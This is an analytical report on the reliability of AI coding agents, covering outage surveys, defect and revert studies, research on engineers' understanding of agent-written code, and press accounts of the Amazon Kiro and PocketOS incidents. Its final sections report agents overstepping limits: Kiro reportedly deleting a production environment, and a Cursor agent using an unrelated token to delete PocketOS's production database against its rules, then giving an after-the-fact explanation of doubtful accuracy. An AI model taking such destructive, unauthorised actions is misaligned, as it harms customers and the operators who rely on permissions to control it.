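The best-known figure on outages comes from a survey that the research firm Coleman Parkes carried out for the debugging company Undo (InfoQ, *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates*, 2026). In the survey, 81% of engineering leaders said their company had had at least one "production incident or service outage linked to" AI coding tools in the previous six months (Stokel-Walker, *AI code causes real world production outages*, 2026). The respondents were 300 senior leaders at large US and UK companies that develop mission-critical software on complex codebases, and they answered in July and August 2026.

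People have since shortened this to "four in five organisations had outages because of AI code", which is a much stronger claim. An incident can be a slow page that a few customers notice, and respondents had to decide for themselves what "linked to" meant. Another vendor, Qodo, surveyed 500 US engineers and engineering leaders in March 2026 for *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident*. While 89% reported at least one AI-related incident, only one in four reported a complete outage that AI-generated code had directly caused.

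One would also expect a high percentage from large companies even if AI code were very reliable. Suppose a company ships 1,000 AI-assisted changes in six months and one in 600 causes an incident. The chance of at least one incident is 1 − (599/600)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 81%. For a company that ships 10,000 changes, the chance would be the same if only one in 6,000 caused an incident. Without a matching question about code that people wrote, the figure can't show whether AI made incidents more common.

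Undo sells tools for finding the causes of bugs, and several of the other results suit its business. Respondents said their engineers spent 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 producing code, and 93% said an AI hallucination had led to a wrong diagnosis. Even if honest, these answers are managers' estimates of other people's work. New Relic, which sells software for monitoring live systems, got a similar result from 200 US respondents. Tarre (2026), in *AI code praised in review, but faults rise in production*, reports that 78% of them saw more incidents once AI-generated code went live. The surveys make it reasonable to conclude that incidents involving AI-assisted code are now common at big companies, but they are close to useless for estimating a rate.

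### Faults found in review and faults found later

Counting problems in the code itself avoids relying on managers' memories. CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025) compares 470 open-source pull requests and finds an average of 10.83 issues in those written with AI, about 1.7 times the average of 6.45 in the others. Logic and correctness problems were 75% more common with AI, and readability problems were more than three times as common. Automated tools reviewed the pull requests, according to Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts*. CodeRabbit sells an AI code reviewer and recommends using one at the end of its post.

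CodeRabbit couldn't confirm who had written each pull request. It found signs of an AI co-author in 320 and assumed that people had written the other 150. Some of those 150 probably contained unlabelled AI code. If AI code is worse, mislabelling them would make the gap look too small. If a third of the "human" group was AI-written and had the AI group's average, the true human average would be about 4.3 issues and the ratio about 2.5.

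Pull request size could instead exaggerate the difference, since CodeRabbit counted issues per pull request, not per line. If the AI-assisted pull requests were 68% longer on average, size could account for the whole difference. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) found a similar pattern in 1,210 merged bug fixes from five agents. Some agents seemed to introduce many more issues than others, but the differences mostly vanished after adjusting for how much code each fix changed.

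Agents do better in studies that follow code after the merge. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, looked for reverts within 90 days of merging in public pull requests from five agents and from people working in some of the same repositories. The rate was 11.5% for people, 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% for Devin. The rates for the other three agents, including Claude Code, were statistically indistinguishable from the rate for people. The measure is rough because it counts later commits that touched the pull request's most-changed file and had a revert-like message, so it may include reverts of somebody else's change to that file. That could be one reason the rates are so much higher than in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), where developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits, 32% less often than human commits. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software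 Development?* (2026) traced bug fixes back to the changes that introduced the bugs, and again found that agents did about as well as people or better.

These results don't necessarily contradict CodeRabbit's, because a fault that a reviewer catches can't later cause a revert. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026) found both patterns in one codebase. AI-generated changes failed to build about 1.3 times as often as human ones, yet developers reverted them less often after release. The most likely explanation is that automatic checks and reviewers removed the extra faults, in which case AI code needs more checking to be as reliable as human code.

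Some faults may also take longer than 90 days to appear. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) describes experiments in which an agent had to extend code written by either a person or an agent. In some cases both versions passed the original tests, but the agent's next change worked only on the human-written version.

### More code, more failures

Companies that adopt agents usually ship more code, and more code means more failures even if its quality stays the same. Spotify reviewed its quality and reliability controls because its monthly merged changes had more than doubled, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). The following figures are invented, but the increases are similar to those at real companies.

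| | Pull requests a month | Lines in each | Defects per 1,000 lines | Defects a month | Defects per 100 pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 40 | 0.5 | 20 | 2 |
| Twice as many pull requests | 2,000 | 40 | 0.5 | 40 | 2 |
| Each is also half as long again | 2,000 | 60 | 0.5 | 60 | 3 |
| The code also improves by a fifth | 2,000 | 60 | 0.4 | 48 | 2.4 |

In the last row, each line is less likely to contain a defect than before AI, but customers encounter more than twice as many defects because there is so much more code. They have good reason to complain, since the total affects them and the rate per line does not. Still, the agent does not write worse code than the engineers did.

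Figures in Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) suggest that bugs per pull request can rise while bugs per line fall. Faros, which sells software that collects engineering data, used records from 22,000 developers to compare the same teams in their quarters of lowest and highest AI use. Bugs per pull request rose 28.7%, while the average pull request grew 51.3%, which implies that bugs per line fell by about 15%. This estimate is rough because the two averages may come from different teams, and Faros says it has not yet examined whether bugs still rose after adjusting for pull request size.

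Faros' most alarming number is a 242.7% increase in incidents per pull request, which is too large for pull request size to explain. However, monthly incidents rose only 57.9%. For both figures to hold for the same teams, the number of pull requests would have had to fall by more than half, yet Faros reports that merged pull requests per developer rose 16.2%. Presumably the averages cover different sets of teams, or a few teams that started with very few incidents inflate the ratio. The increase in monthly incidents is easier to believe, though it compares different periods, and a company's customers and systems may have grown in the meantime.

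A failure rate can also overstate an improvement. In one scenario simulated in *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026), a team went from 10.7 changes per release to 6.7. The share of its releases that failed fell, mostly because it made more releases, but failures per week fell only 5%. Engineers who keep agents on a short leash make small changes, so a failure rate per change could overstate the benefit of their method in the same way.

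Small changes have some support from DORA, a Google Cloud research programme that surveys software teams every year. Its 2025 survey covered 5,000 people, according to TechTarget. In 2024, DORA found that teams using more AI delivered less and had less stable releases. Its lead, Nathen Harvey, told theCUBE Research that in 2025 "throughput turned around, but instability persists". *AI doesn't fix your engineering org. It amplifies whatever's already there* (Sev, 2026) lists small batches, frequent commits and reliable ways to undo a release among the recommendations in DORA's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025). These are all parts of the short-leash method, although DORA's advice doesn't require anyone to approve each edit.

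Faros disputes DORA's view that good engineering practices protect a team, because teams with strong practices in its data deteriorated like the rest. It argues that its own records of what happened are better evidence than surveys of how developers feel. That is a fair criticism of surveys, but Faros' incident figures are too inconsistent to settle the disagreement. DORA's latest report, on the return on investment from AI, is mainly a budgeting guide for managers, so the 2025 survey remains DORA's main evidence on stability.

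### Different tasks, missing labels and newer models

Agents and people also do different work. Suppose both break something in 2% of easy changes and 10% of hard ones. If 90% of the agents' changes are easy but only half of the people's are, the agents will break something 2.8% of the time and the people 6%. The agents would look about twice as safe, though both are equally skilled. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) reports a gap of about this size, with changes that might break other software in 3.45% of agents' patches and 7.40% of people's. Kraishan acknowledges the same problem with the revert rates, since nobody assigned the tasks at random.

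Records of who wrote the code are also poor. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) points out that developers mix AI and human code in the same files and don't always say when they used AI. Many repository studies therefore use pull requests that carry an agent's name. In Faros' data, agents opened fewer than 1% of pull requests on their own, even though 80% of teams used AI regularly. Findings about pull requests labelled this way may not apply to those an engineer submits under their own name after approving Claude Code's edits.

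Most repository records also begin at the commit, so they miss much of the effect of close supervision, which comes earlier. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined this earlier stage in a codebase written wholly by AI. In roughly 105 rounds of code generation, the agent made and corrected 15 errors before committing, four in the program itself and 11 in its tests. Researchers would need similar logs from closely supervised sessions to find out how many errors the person catches that the agent and its tests would have missed.

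By the time researchers publish, the models are usually out of date. The pull requests Kraishan studied end in July 2025, and CodeRabbit's report came out that December. In Baumann and colleagues' first dataset, released in April 2026, 44.3% of the code that agents produced ended up in a commit. In the September release, 59.4% did. Better models may explain part of the increase, but the later release also covers many more projects and a different mix of agents.

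### The outages of 11–17 November 2026

When several well-known services fail in the same week, many people now suspect AI-written code. TechRadar's *Your cloud vendors are shipping AI-generated code* called a cluster of outages in late 2025 "a leading indicator" of what AI-assisted development would bring. A year later, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency all had outages between 11 and 17 November. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration also caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years.

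The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage. These statements come from the organisations whose systems failed, some of which would rather not discuss the details, and AI-written code could have contributed to one or more of the outages even if they had no common cause. But there is no good reason to count that week as evidence against coding agents.

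Clusters also happen by chance. If newsworthy outages occurred independently at an average of two a week, a week with five or more would occur two or three times a year. The true average is unknown, but people remember bad weeks better than quiet ones.

AI was indirectly connected to at least one of the failures. AI models have become good at finding security flaws, so organisations are rushing to patch their systems, and a hurried patch can break things. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to this kind of patching. AI can therefore contribute to an outage without writing any of the faulty code, and it is unclear how a manager should report such a case in a survey about "AI-linked" incidents.

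### A trial of the short leash

To find out whether the short leash reduces defects, a large company could randomly split engineers who already use agents into two groups. One group would read and approve every diff in manual mode. The other would let the agent work in auto mode and read only the finished pull request. Both groups would use the same model and tests and get the same final review from a colleague.

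Ideally both groups would also do the same tasks, but a company can ship only one version of each feature. Instead, someone who doesn't know which group each engineer is in should assign tasks from a single list. Otherwise a manager might give the delicate jobs to the engineers who read every diff. Engineers should stay in one group throughout, because what they learn from reading diffs would help them on later tasks in the other group.

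The company would then follow each task in production for at least 90 days. The people who trace incidents shouldn't know which method produced the code, and they should count defects per task rather than per pull request, since the short-leash group will probably split its work into smaller pull requests. The results should also include engineers who were supposed to read every diff but started clicking through them, because a method can fail when people get tired of it.

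If 10% of loosely supervised tasks led to a production defect and the short leash halved that rate, the trial would need about 870 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. If the rates were 2% and 1%, it would need about 4,600. Both numbers would be somewhat higher in practice because one engineer's tasks tend to resemble each other. Even the larger number is feasible, since 100 developers at the company He and colleagues studied merged about that many pull requests in a month.

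The trial would be much more useful with a third group of engineers, who would use auto mode and spend the time they saved writing tests. Close supervision takes hours, so comparing it with another use of those hours is a stricter evaluation than comparing it with less checking alone.

A laboratory study has already tried one part of such a trial by giving everyone the same tasks with known defects. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that passed the automatic checks. The instructions had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants failed to fix the defect in 43 of 71 cases, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at four or five out of five.

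Participants who fixed the defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. Self-described advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, but those groups had only seven and six people. The agent's edits went straight into the file for every participant, so the study can't show whether approving each edit would have helped.

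Participants fixed 12 of 24 planted defects that came straight after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they fit the idea that people become careful after a failure and soon relax again. At work, an engineer may go days without seeing the agent fail, so a trial that packs many planted defects into an afternoon would probably make close reading look more effective than it is.

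## Effects on engineers' understanding of their code

Defect counts can't show whether anyone at a company still understands its software. A payment system can run for a year without trouble before the team discovers, during an outage, that nobody knows how it works.

### Programming as theory building

An engineer who understands a program can predict what it will do with an unusual input, explain the reasons for its design, and repair it under pressure. People often have one of these abilities without the others. An engineer at the online shop might know that a visitor's 21st reset request in an hour will fail, but not why the limit is 20 or what else would break if someone raised it.

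In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' knowledge, and that the code is secondary. He called this knowledge a "theory", in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. Someone with a theory of an activity can do it and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer with the theory of a program knows what each part of the code corresponds to in the world and why it is there. That programmer can also see what a requested feature has in common with things the program already does, and so where it belongs.

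Naur's main example was a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run. One team wrote it, and a second team set out to extend it with the help of the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and the first team's advice. The second team still proposed several major changes that ignored facilities already in the compiler and would have wrecked its simplicity. The first team spotted these problems immediately and suggested simpler solutions. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the first team's help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made that structure useless.

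Naur considered a program dead once the team that held its theory broke up, even if the program still produced useful results. He thought a new team could never recover the theory from the code and documents alone, and would usually do better to start again. By this definition, code that an agent wrote and nobody read is already dead when it ships, because no team ever held its theory.

### Bainbridge on automation and practice

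*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes a related problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator has to take over when something goes wrong, which requires more skill than usual. But because the machine does the routine work, the operator gets hardly any practice.

The operator also loses track of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled a plant by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for its current state. An operator who suddenly has to take over doesn't have that time.

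Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" reported a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills. The most successful automated systems might need the most investment in training, because their operators would rarely have to step in.

Many of the engineers who now supervise agents learned by writing code themselves, so the same concern applies to whoever replaces them. The comparison is limited because code stays still while an engineer reads it, and a team can often undo a bad release. Bainbridge saw automatic shutdown as a straightforward solution where stopping the machine is simple and cheap, but aircraft in flight were the hard case.

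### The skill-formation experiment

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether people learn less when AI helps them with unfamiliar work. The participants were 52 programmers, most with at least four years' experience, who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio as fast as they could. A randomly chosen half had an AI chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

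The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. The AI group wasn't significantly faster. The gap in scores was widest on debugging questions, probably because people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. It was narrowest on questions about reading code.

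Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| What participants did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had the AI write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Kept asking the AI to fix or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
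| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had the AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the group without AI, while the 12 in the first three averaged 33%. But participants chose their own style, and curious people may both ask more questions and learn more. The 86% comes from only two people.

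The study was part of Anthropic's fellowship programme, and its result is somewhat more believable because it is awkward for a company that sells coding agents. But it measured how well people learned a new library, not how well they understood their own code, and the assistant was a chatbot running GPT-4o, now an old model. Shen and Tamkin expected agents to reduce learning more than chatbots do, because people using agents need to think less about what to ask.

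### Later studies of people's own code

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and developers write one short piece of code by hand and another with an AI chatbot. The participants only read the description of a third task. The researchers then planted errors in both pieces of code and in a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked participants to find them.

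| | Own code | Code made with AI | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Time per error found (adjusted) | 32.5 seconds | 41.6 seconds | 87.2 seconds |

Participants knew the AI code less well than their own, but much better than code they had never seen. When they searched for errors, having produced the code with AI saved them about five-sixths as much time, compared with unfamiliar code, as having written it by hand. Using AI also saved about ten minutes of programming and made the search for errors only 30 seconds longer. Some participants had barely looked at the code, and one recalled thinking, "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self." The overall tradeoff is good, but each task was a single function and participants were tested in the same session.

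*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), by Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, is the closest study to the short leash. They asked 54 computer science students to build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Some had an agent that edited their files and showed diffs to accept or reject. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they wrote most of the code themselves. The students then answered questions about their code without access to their files.

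| Type of question | Agent group | Chatbot group |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these two snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this code for? | 63% | 86% |
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| What would happen if this line changed? | 74% | 75% |

The agent group could barely recognise its own code. It did little better on the snippet questions than guessing, which would get half of them right. It did as well as the chatbot group at predicting the effect of a change, but Balepur and colleagues suspect those questions were too easy.

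The students then had 20 minutes to add features without the agent. The agent group started with more complete and accurate code but did no better overall. A statistical analysis suggested that their weaker understanding of the code roughly cancelled out the advantage of its better quality.

In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) studied ten experienced developers who used an agent to add features to an unfamiliar codebase of 67,000 lines. One passed 112 of the 136 tests but scored zero out of 14 for explaining the work, and said, "I didn't really look at any files." Another passed only 31 tests but scored ten for explanation.

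Not every study finds a loss of understanding. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment by Alakmeh and colleagues in which 21 people understood code about equally well with and without AI. But the participants who let the AI steer them struggled when they had to work without it.

### Cognitive debt

Ward Cunningham introduced the debt metaphor to software in 1992. A team that ships immature code saves time at first but loses time later, when the code slows down every change. The metaphor became known as technical debt.

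"Cognitive debt" is a newer term, and people use it in several ways. Oertel and colleagues trace it to a 2025 study by Kosmyna and colleagues, who used it to describe weaker mental engagement in people writing essays with ChatGPT. Storey applied it to software teams that lose their shared understanding of a system, and Ahmad has written about "comprehension debt" in student projects. Tavantzis and colleagues' review of 76 practitioner sources, *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), describes a growing gap between what software does and what its developers understand.

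Unlike technical debt, which a new engineer can find in the code and clean up, cognitive debt is a gap in people's understanding of the code, so a team can have a lot of it even when its code is tidy and well tested. It also differs from person to person. If the only engineer who understands the shop's payment code resigns, the team's cognitive debt jumps even though the code hasn't changed. Refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does, can reduce technical debt but may add to cognitive debt if an agent does it and nobody follows the changes.

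The debt metaphor makes the consequences of not understanding code sound more certain than they are. If a program never breaks and never needs to change, engineers never have to make up for not understanding it. When they do, it may take little effort if an agent can explain the code on request.

### An engineer on call

Suppose the online shop also sells a monthly coffee subscription. An agent wrote the renewal code and the tests passed, but nobody read the code. Five weeks later, an alert wakes the on-call engineer because a third of renewals are timing out.

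The code waits ten seconds for the payment service to reply and makes up to three attempts. Tonight the service takes 15 seconds. It completes each charge, but by then the code has timed out and sent another, so some customers pay three times. An engineer who knew the code would quickly suspect duplicate charges, because a timeout doesn't show whether the payment went through. This engineer sees failed renewals and restarts the program, which is a reasonable first move with most software. The restart puts the unfinished renewals back in the queue, and the program charges those customers again.

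The engineer then asks an agent for help. Within a few minutes it has read the code and the logs, found the repeated charges and suggested turning off the retries. The diagnosis is correct, but the code also cancels a customer's coffee subscription when the last attempt fails. With only one attempt, every slow reply would cause a cancellation. The agent would probably find this if the engineer asked what else depended on the retries.

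Neither of them can tell from the code whether the shop wanted those cancellations. Somebody may have asked for them, or the agent that wrote the code may have added them on its own. The engineer pauses all renewals until morning, which is safe and does little harm because coffee subscriptions can wait. Pausing the main checkout would have cost the shop a night's sales.

In this case, AI supplied much of what the engineer didn't know about the program's behaviour, but not the reason for that behaviour. A saved copy of the original request might have helped more than a colleague's vague memory of approving the diff.

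### The dispute over Ewerlöf's essay

In *Coding is NOT solved*, Alex Ewerlöf (2026) argues that engineers can't leave understanding to AI because owning software requires understanding it: "You cannot be responsible for what you don't understand." Without that understanding, they can't reason about the system or fix it when the AI fails.

Ewerlöf thinks how carefully people read code should depend on how much risk the business can tolerate. It can tolerate less when one failure affects many customers or spreads to other systems, and more when engineers can notice a failure early and contain it. Personal tools, prototypes and throwaway scripts with easily checked results don't strictly need reading.

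The essay also claims that coding is one of the last areas current AI models will take over. That looks wrong, given that agents had already rewritten Bun in 11 days, but the argument about ownership doesn't depend on that claim. If agents hardly ever fail, Bainbridge's reasoning suggests that engineers will be even less prepared when a failure happens.

One objection is that reading code has never guaranteed understanding it. Naur's second team had all the code and documentation and still misunderstood the design. Engineers have also long been on call for code written by colleagues who left years ago, and for libraries whose source nobody at the company has read.

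Another objection is that AI can investigate a system more thoroughly than a tired person can. It can search the whole codebase, trace a request through it and try out a suspected cause on a copy. The practitioners in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* see AI as both a cause of cognitive debt and a possible remedy. The developer in Qiao and colleagues' study who passed 112 tests without understanding the work also counts against Naur's view that changing a program well requires having its theory. Naur could reply that tests don't show whether a change fits the design, and that his second team's patches might have passed tests too.

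These objections refute the idea that everyone must read every line, but they weaken Ewerlöf's main point less. AI makes it easier to understand code when the need arises, but somebody still has to ask the right question and recognise a wrong answer, and an agent can't explain a business decision that nobody wrote down. If software can safely stop for a few hours, it may be enough for someone to work out how it works after it fails, but if it has to keep running, someone needs to understand it already.

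### Whether approving small diffs builds understanding

okTurtles' engineers read every diff largely to keep their grasp of the code. Balepur and colleagues provide some support for this. Students who accepted the agent's changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for those who let changes through automatically. The file-by-file group also knew more about web programming beforehand, which by the paper's own regression would explain about six of the 16 points.

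Even the file-by-file group scored below the chatbot group's average of about 84%. But people in the agent group each sent about six prompts and ended up with around 125 lines of JavaScript alone, so many of the changes must have been large, and this was not a fair test of small diffs. An engineer who approves ten lines at a time might do better.

Qiao and colleagues' results are less encouraging. The four developers who did well on both tests and explanations spent about a quarter of their time watching the agent work, and often tried out the running application. They had the code open only 1.5% of the time. The group that spent the most time reviewing the agent's changes had lower explanation scores. A study of ten people proves little, but this one suggests that developers may learn as much from running the program as from reading diffs.

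Approving small diffs probably builds some understanding, mostly of the lines on the screen and less of how the parts fit together. The approval itself may contribute very little. In the other experiments, people seemed to learn more when they asked questions, fixed errors or wrote some of the code. The shop engineer who refused the faulty check on visitors had to work out what was wrong and explain it, which is closer to writing code than to clicking "yes". But that engineer already knew about the load balancer, so the refusal partly reflected existing understanding. Someone who approves 50 diffs without predicting, questioning or refusing anything may gain little more than a sense of familiarity.

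In experiments by Oertel and colleagues and by Balepur and colleagues, participants who rated their understanding higher tended to perform better. Still, 18 of the 33 people who gave ratings in the Oertel experiment rated their understanding of their own code and the AI-assisted code the same, although participants on average found fewer errors in the AI-assisted code.

A company could settle much of this with a randomised trial of the short leash that tested the engineers as well as counting defects. A month after each task, without warning, it would ask them to rate how well they understood the code. They would then predict what the code does with an unusual input, explain one design decision, and repair a planted fault in a staging copy. If the engineers who had approved every diff rated their understanding higher but did no better on these tests than the others, the short leash would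 be raising their confidence without improving their understanding.

Engineers should use AI for half of the repairs and work without it for the other half. If reading diffs helped only when AI was unavailable, it would just protect engineers against losing access to the tools. If it also helped engineers who were using an agent, Ewerlöf's case would be much stronger.

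## Who was blamed in the Amazon and PocketOS incidents

When a company explains an outage, it usually blames somebody. Between February and April 2026, the press covered several cases in which a coding agent or an AI assistant had helped break a live system. Some happened at Amazon, one happened at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, and one involved the engineer Alexey Grigorev. Nearly everything outsiders know about these cases comes from the people involved, most of whom had something to sell or defend, so it helps to separate what both sides accept from what only one side claims.

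### Kiro and the deleted environment

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let the company's own coding agent, Kiro, make changes to one of AWS's systems. According to GeekWire's summary of a Financial Times report, four people familiar with the matter said that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" (the setup in which the service runs) and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

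The newspaper published this on 19 February 2026, and Amazon replied the next day, blaming "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program can use). Amazon said the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it.

Both sides therefore accept that an interruption occurred in December, that an AI tool was involved, and that somebody had too much access. The claims that the interruption lasted 13 hours and that Kiro deleted a production environment come from anonymous employees. Amazon called the interruption "brief" without giving a length, and TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion. Amazon was publicly rebutting the original article and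 had good reason to deny the deletion if it could, so the employees are probably right about that.

The newspaper also reported a second incident involving AI tools. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. The denial therefore covers only where the event happened and leaves open whether an AI tool was involved.

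Amazon's defence also conflates two controls. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026) quotes the company as saying that Kiro by default "requests authorization before taking any action", but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The authorization request is a prompt that a person answers, while the permissions belong to the role, which determines what the engineer's account can do. A broad role explains why a deletion would succeed, but not why nobody refused it at the prompt. Either someone approved the action or someone had switched the prompts off. Amazon's statements don't settle which, but the senior employee's remark suggests the prompts were off.

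Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand. A script or a tired engineer with the same permissions could have done the same damage. But a script deletes only what its author specified, and few engineers would begin work on a cost-tracking tool by removing its whole environment. An overly broad role is more dangerous when the agent using it picks its own steps. Amazon doesn't always blame the user, and it attributed a much larger outage in October 2025, which disrupted Snapchat and Venmo for 15 hours, to a bug in its automation software.

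The company then made peer review mandatory for production access. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers shouldn't have that much access without peer review, "AI or not". This seems right, and it is hard to reconcile with "user error", because one engineer can't introduce a review rule for all of AWS. Amazon's managers had also set a goal of 80% weekly use for Kiro and were tracking who adopted it. A company that pushes its staff to use an agent has good reason to check first what the agent could reach through their accounts.

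### The outages in Amazon's shop

In March 2026, Amazon's retail staff met to discuss several outages that had hit the shop's website and app within about a week. Nolan (2026) reports in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* that an early version of Amazon's internal documents listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors behind a run of incidents. CNBC and the Financial Times saw the documents. According to CNBC, someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. They may have deleted it because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing.

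Amazon replied that the outages were unrelated, that only one involved an AI tool, and that none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied reports that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. Wharton's review of accountable AI had described such a requirement, under which senior engineers reviewed AI-assisted changes, so its account is now in dispute. Some of the confusion may come from AWS's peer review rule for production access, which it had already announced.

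Amazon's explanation of the one AI-related outage is a little strange. It says the cause was "unrelated to AI", and then describes an engineer acting on bad advice from an AI tool. The chain seems to have had four links:

1. Somebody let a wiki page go out of date.
2. The AI tool drew advice from it.
3. The engineer followed the advice.
4. Amazon's systems let the mistake have a "broader impact than it should have".

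Amazon has a point, because the engineer might have read the same page and made the same mistake without the tool. But "unrelated" is too strong. An engineer who opened the page might also have noticed how old it was, or asked the person who wrote it. The tool passed on the content without a warning about its age, or at least Amazon doesn't mention one.

This case is uncomfortable for supporters of close supervision. By Amazon's account, a person took the action that caused the outage, so there was no agent to stop at a permission prompt and no AI-written code to review. The closest equivalent to a short leash would have been to ask the tool which page its advice came from and read that page.

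### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS's customers use its software for reservations, payments and tracking their vehicles. The company kept its data with Railway, a cloud infrastructure provider, and wrote code with Cursor, a coding tool that was running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The fullest account of what went wrong is a long post by the founder, Jer Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. In Crane's telling, the deletion happened like this:

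1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into credentials that didn't match.
2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage space that holds a database's files.
3. It looked for a token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It used the token to send a deletion request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway instructions. The volume held the production database.
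5. Railway deleted the volume immediately. PocketOS's backups were in the same volume, and they went too.

The deletion took nine seconds. Railway confirms the token, the request and the immediate deletion, which are the parts it could see. The only evidence of what the agent was trying to do comes from Crane and from text the agent produced afterwards.

News reports are vague about when the deletion happened, but Crane's post places it on Friday 24 April, the date the AI Incident Database also gives. The post refers to "yesterday afternoon" and "this morning — Saturday", and Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) shows the post dated 25 April.

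On Saturday, people came to collect their rental cars and found that the rental firms had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

### What the agent's "confession" is worth

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, hadn't checked, and had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane presents this as an admission, "the agent on the record, in writing".

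Commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, objected that a model asked to explain an action will write something plausible, whether or not it matches what produced the action. They are right that the explanation shouldn't be treated as a reliable account of why the agent acted. It can still point people to instructions the agent had been given, which they can check against the settings.

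One of the rules the agent quoted prohibited destructive "git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git is the program that stores commits, and deleting a Railway volume is not a git command. The agent still plainly went against the rule's purpose, since nobody had asked it to delete anything. But a rule about one program does little to prevent damage through another, and even a well-worded rule would only have been text that the model might not follow. Crane similarly wants enforcement in the API and the tokens, "not in a paragraph of text".

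### Crane's case against Cursor and Railway

Crane complains that Cursor advertised guardrails against commands that could alter or destroy production environments, and that the guardrails didn't work. He lists earlier failures, including a critical bug in plan mode that a Cursor employee acknowledged in December 2025. Plan mode is supposed to restrict the agent to reading until the user approves its plan. A Hacker News commenter quotes a later message from Crane saying that the PocketOS agent had also been in plan mode. A reply on the Cursor forum describes Opus 4.6 writing code in plan mode as a known issue, which makes Crane's claim more believable.

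If Crane is right about the mode, Cursor failed badly, because its product took an action the company had told users it would hold back. But in his original post he doesn't say that the agent was in plan mode, or whether anyone saw a prompt before the deletion. Cursor could presumably clear this up from its logs. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports no statement from Cursor or Anthropic by the time the data was recovered.

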